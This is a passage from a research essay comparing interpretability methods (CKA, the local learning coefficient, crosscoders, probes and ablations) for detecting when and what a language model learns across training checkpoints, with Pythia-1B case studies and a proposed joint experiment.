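In Nemotron-H, the earlier mid-training stage had the opposite result. CKA on mathematics prompts fell to about 0.41 in one layer, while the share of problems solved slipped from 66.6% to 61.6%. How much CKA changed was therefore a poor guide to how much ability changed. Weight change was no better a guide, since reinforcement learning changed the weights about as much when it started from a base model, where it helped far less.

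The high CKA scores are also less informative than they look, because they come from 200 prompts, with the activations averaged over each prompt. The formula given earlier predicts a CKA of 0.95 even for unrelated random activations with 200 inputs and 4,096 neurons, the width of LLaMA-3.1's layers. This upward bias is probably smaller for real activations, which vary along fewer directions, but resampling the prompts, as *PRISM* did, can't reveal it. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) uses linear CKA only to describe overall geometry and warns against using it to infer what a linear readout can separate.

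Probes at the tokens that determine a step in a model's reasoning would be a better test of what reinforcement learning changed. An LLC curve would need a substitute for the usual loss. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory behind the LLC to reinforcement learning using one candidate, regret, which is the gap between a policy's reward and the best possible reward.

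### A workflow for one training run

Each method misses different things, so it makes sense to use the broad methods to find when something changed and the specific ones to find what changed. The table shows roughly how much compute each method needs for a one-billion-parameter language model with 50 checkpoints, on one data-centre GPU unless stated otherwise.

| Step | Input | Rough compute | Main false alarm |
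|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity maps | Activations on 10,000 short passages | Under an hour | Uneven checkpoint spacing or a few extreme inputs create an edge |
| LLC curve | Weights, training text and loss | 25 hours, plus calibration | The curve is the loss curve upside down |
| Crosscoder | Activations from three checkpoints on 400 million tokens | 12 hours | The dictionary splits or drops a feature |
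| Probes | Labelled examples | A few hours on a laptop | The label is readable before training |
| Ablation | Examples with a scorable answer | Minutes per checkpoint | The removal damages something else |

The LLC figure is scaled down from the 3.5 hours that one estimate took for Pythia-6.9B. Bayazit and colleagues reported the crosscoder figure for models of about this size. For probes, Reblitz-Richardson ran all the main experiments in about six hours on a laptop, covering dozens of checkpoints of models with one and seven billion parameters.

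CKA maps and the LLC curve are most useful together for finding when something changed. If CKA falls while the LLC stays level, the layer may only be encoding the same information differently, and comparing a frozen probe with a retrained one can help to check this. If the LLC moves while CKA stays high throughout, some weights may have become redundant, or a weak property may have become important. A window in which both change is probably the best place to look first. SVCCA takes little extra compute once the activations are saved. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a study of networks trained to forget some of their data, found that SVCCA and CKA gave similar patterns across layers.

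The LLC's false alarm comes from its formula, which subtracts the checkpoint's loss from the average loss after disturbing the weights. If the disturbances ruin the model at every checkpoint, the average is roughly constant and the estimate rises as the checkpoint's loss falls. This is close to what happened when Ji and colleagues applied a standard sampler to the whole of Pythia-1B. At the final checkpoint, the sampler raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6, close to the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among all tokens would give. Over the whole run, the estimate had a correlation of -0.99 with the loss. After step 2,000, a constant average explained the curve much less well, so the estimate didn't depend only on the checkpoint's loss.

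A researcher can check for this by plotting the average loss of the disturbed model separately. If that loss is flat and close to the loss from guessing, the bends in the LLC curve give little information beyond the ordinary loss curve. The published LLC curves for larger Pythia models are worth checking in the same way, since estimates in the hundreds imply similarly severe damage to the model.

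The maps and the LLC can both miss a weak property, so an analysis that starts with them may overlook it. It would be sensible to train at least one crosscoder on evenly spaced checkpoints, regardless of where the edges fall.

To find out what changed in each promising window, the researcher can train a crosscoder on a checkpoint before it, one after it and one much later. Bayazit and colleagues chose their checkpoints similarly, using task accuracy and the similarity of activations. They found that crosscoders trained on checkpoints further apart had more dead features and slightly worse reconstructions, so it may not work well to pair a very early checkpoint with the final one.

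In the Lanyon model, the crosscoder might contain a feature that is active on the second occurrence of a surname. A second crosscoder trained with a different seed should contain a similar feature. This check is necessary because, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues, dictionaries that behave similarly need not contain the same features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared different language models using 100 million pairs of activations, had a language model describe the features, and then tested how the relevant ones affected behaviour by pushing the activations along their directions.

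A feature's top passages may all contain repeated surnames even if the model has learned something about repetition in general. To test this, the researcher can label repeated surnames and repeated ordinary words in new passages and train a separate probe for each. If both probes' scores rise in the window, "repeated surnames" was too narrow a description.

Bracket matching in Pythia-1B shows why a probe should also be scored at step 0. Before any training, linear probes could predict how deeply nested a token was with an R² of 0.864 on strings with two types of bracket, but could barely predict the distance to the last unclosed bracket on strings with four types. Both properties are part of a sensible algorithm for the task, so a researcher who probed only the finished model could easily have concluded that training had produced both.

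The last step is to test whether the network uses the feature, by removing the feature's direction at checkpoints before, during and after the window and measuring the effect on predictions. Similarity scores can't replace this test. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models can share features that have no causal role, and that CKA on whole layers misses differences in how individual attention heads contribute.

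Removing random directions controls for general damage. Ji and colleagues removed the directions that recorded which brackets were open, and accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Accuracy stayed between 58.4% and 62.6% when they removed random sets of the same number of directions, which is strong evidence that the model used the bracket directions.

A small effect is harder to interpret. In the same model, the eight attention heads of the first layer could partly substitute for one another, so switching off all eight did far more damage than expected from switching off each one alone. The result can also depend on the random seed used in training. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) studied models that classify sprays of particles from collisions in *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?* Probes showed that two groups of channels in one model each held enough information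 to do the task almost perfectly. Yet removing one of those groups lowered the AUROC by 0.81 in one training run and by only 0.24 and 0.22 in two others.

### The missing joint experiment

No published study appears to have run probes, similarity scores, the LLC and crosscoders on the same checkpoints. Ji and colleagues came closest, using probes, LLC estimates and ablations at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B, but they didn't use CKA or crosscoders. Bayazit and colleagues applied similarity scores, crosscoders and estimated ablations to the same model, at roughly steps 64, 512, 2,000 and 143,000. The two teams studied different tasks, so their results can't be combined directly.

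*Towards Spectroscopy* provides one direct comparison between sparse features and a method based on singular learning theory, by matching token groups to sparse autoencoder features. But the groups came from Pythia-14M and the features from Pythia-70M, so it isn't clear whether the unmatched half is due to differences between the methods or between the models.

A joint experiment could begin with changes that the researchers make themselves, because then they know the right answer. Starting from one checkpoint, they could:

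- recode what an attention head copies and undo the recoding in its output matrix, which should leave the predictions unchanged;
- add a neuron with incoming weights of zero, then compare a copy with large outgoing weights to one with none;
- add a faint signal to a layer at every repeated token and increase its strength until each method detects it;
- add a signal that only one member of the team knows about, and ask the others to find it.

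This would test most of the D entries in the table on a real network and show how much the estimated LLC differs from the exact one. It would also establish a detection threshold for each method, which nobody can determine from an ordinary training run.

Pythia-1B would suit the second part, which needs a real training run, because researchers have already studied both bracket matching and subject-verb agreement in it. One group would mark windows of change using only the similarity maps and the LLC curve. Another would train probes for brackets, agreement and repeated tokens without seeing those windows. The test is whether probe scores rise more often inside the marked windows than inside randomly placed windows of the same length. People who don't know what the probes test for would then describe the crosscoder features from each marked window, and ablations would show which of those features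 the model uses.

With four crosscoders, this would take about 75 GPU-hours for one run, plus calibration and repeats. Repeating it on smaller models trained with several seeds would show whether the result depends on one run. If the marked windows did no better than random ones, there would be little reason to estimate the LLC curve, and spreading crosscoders evenly over training would be a better use of the same compute.
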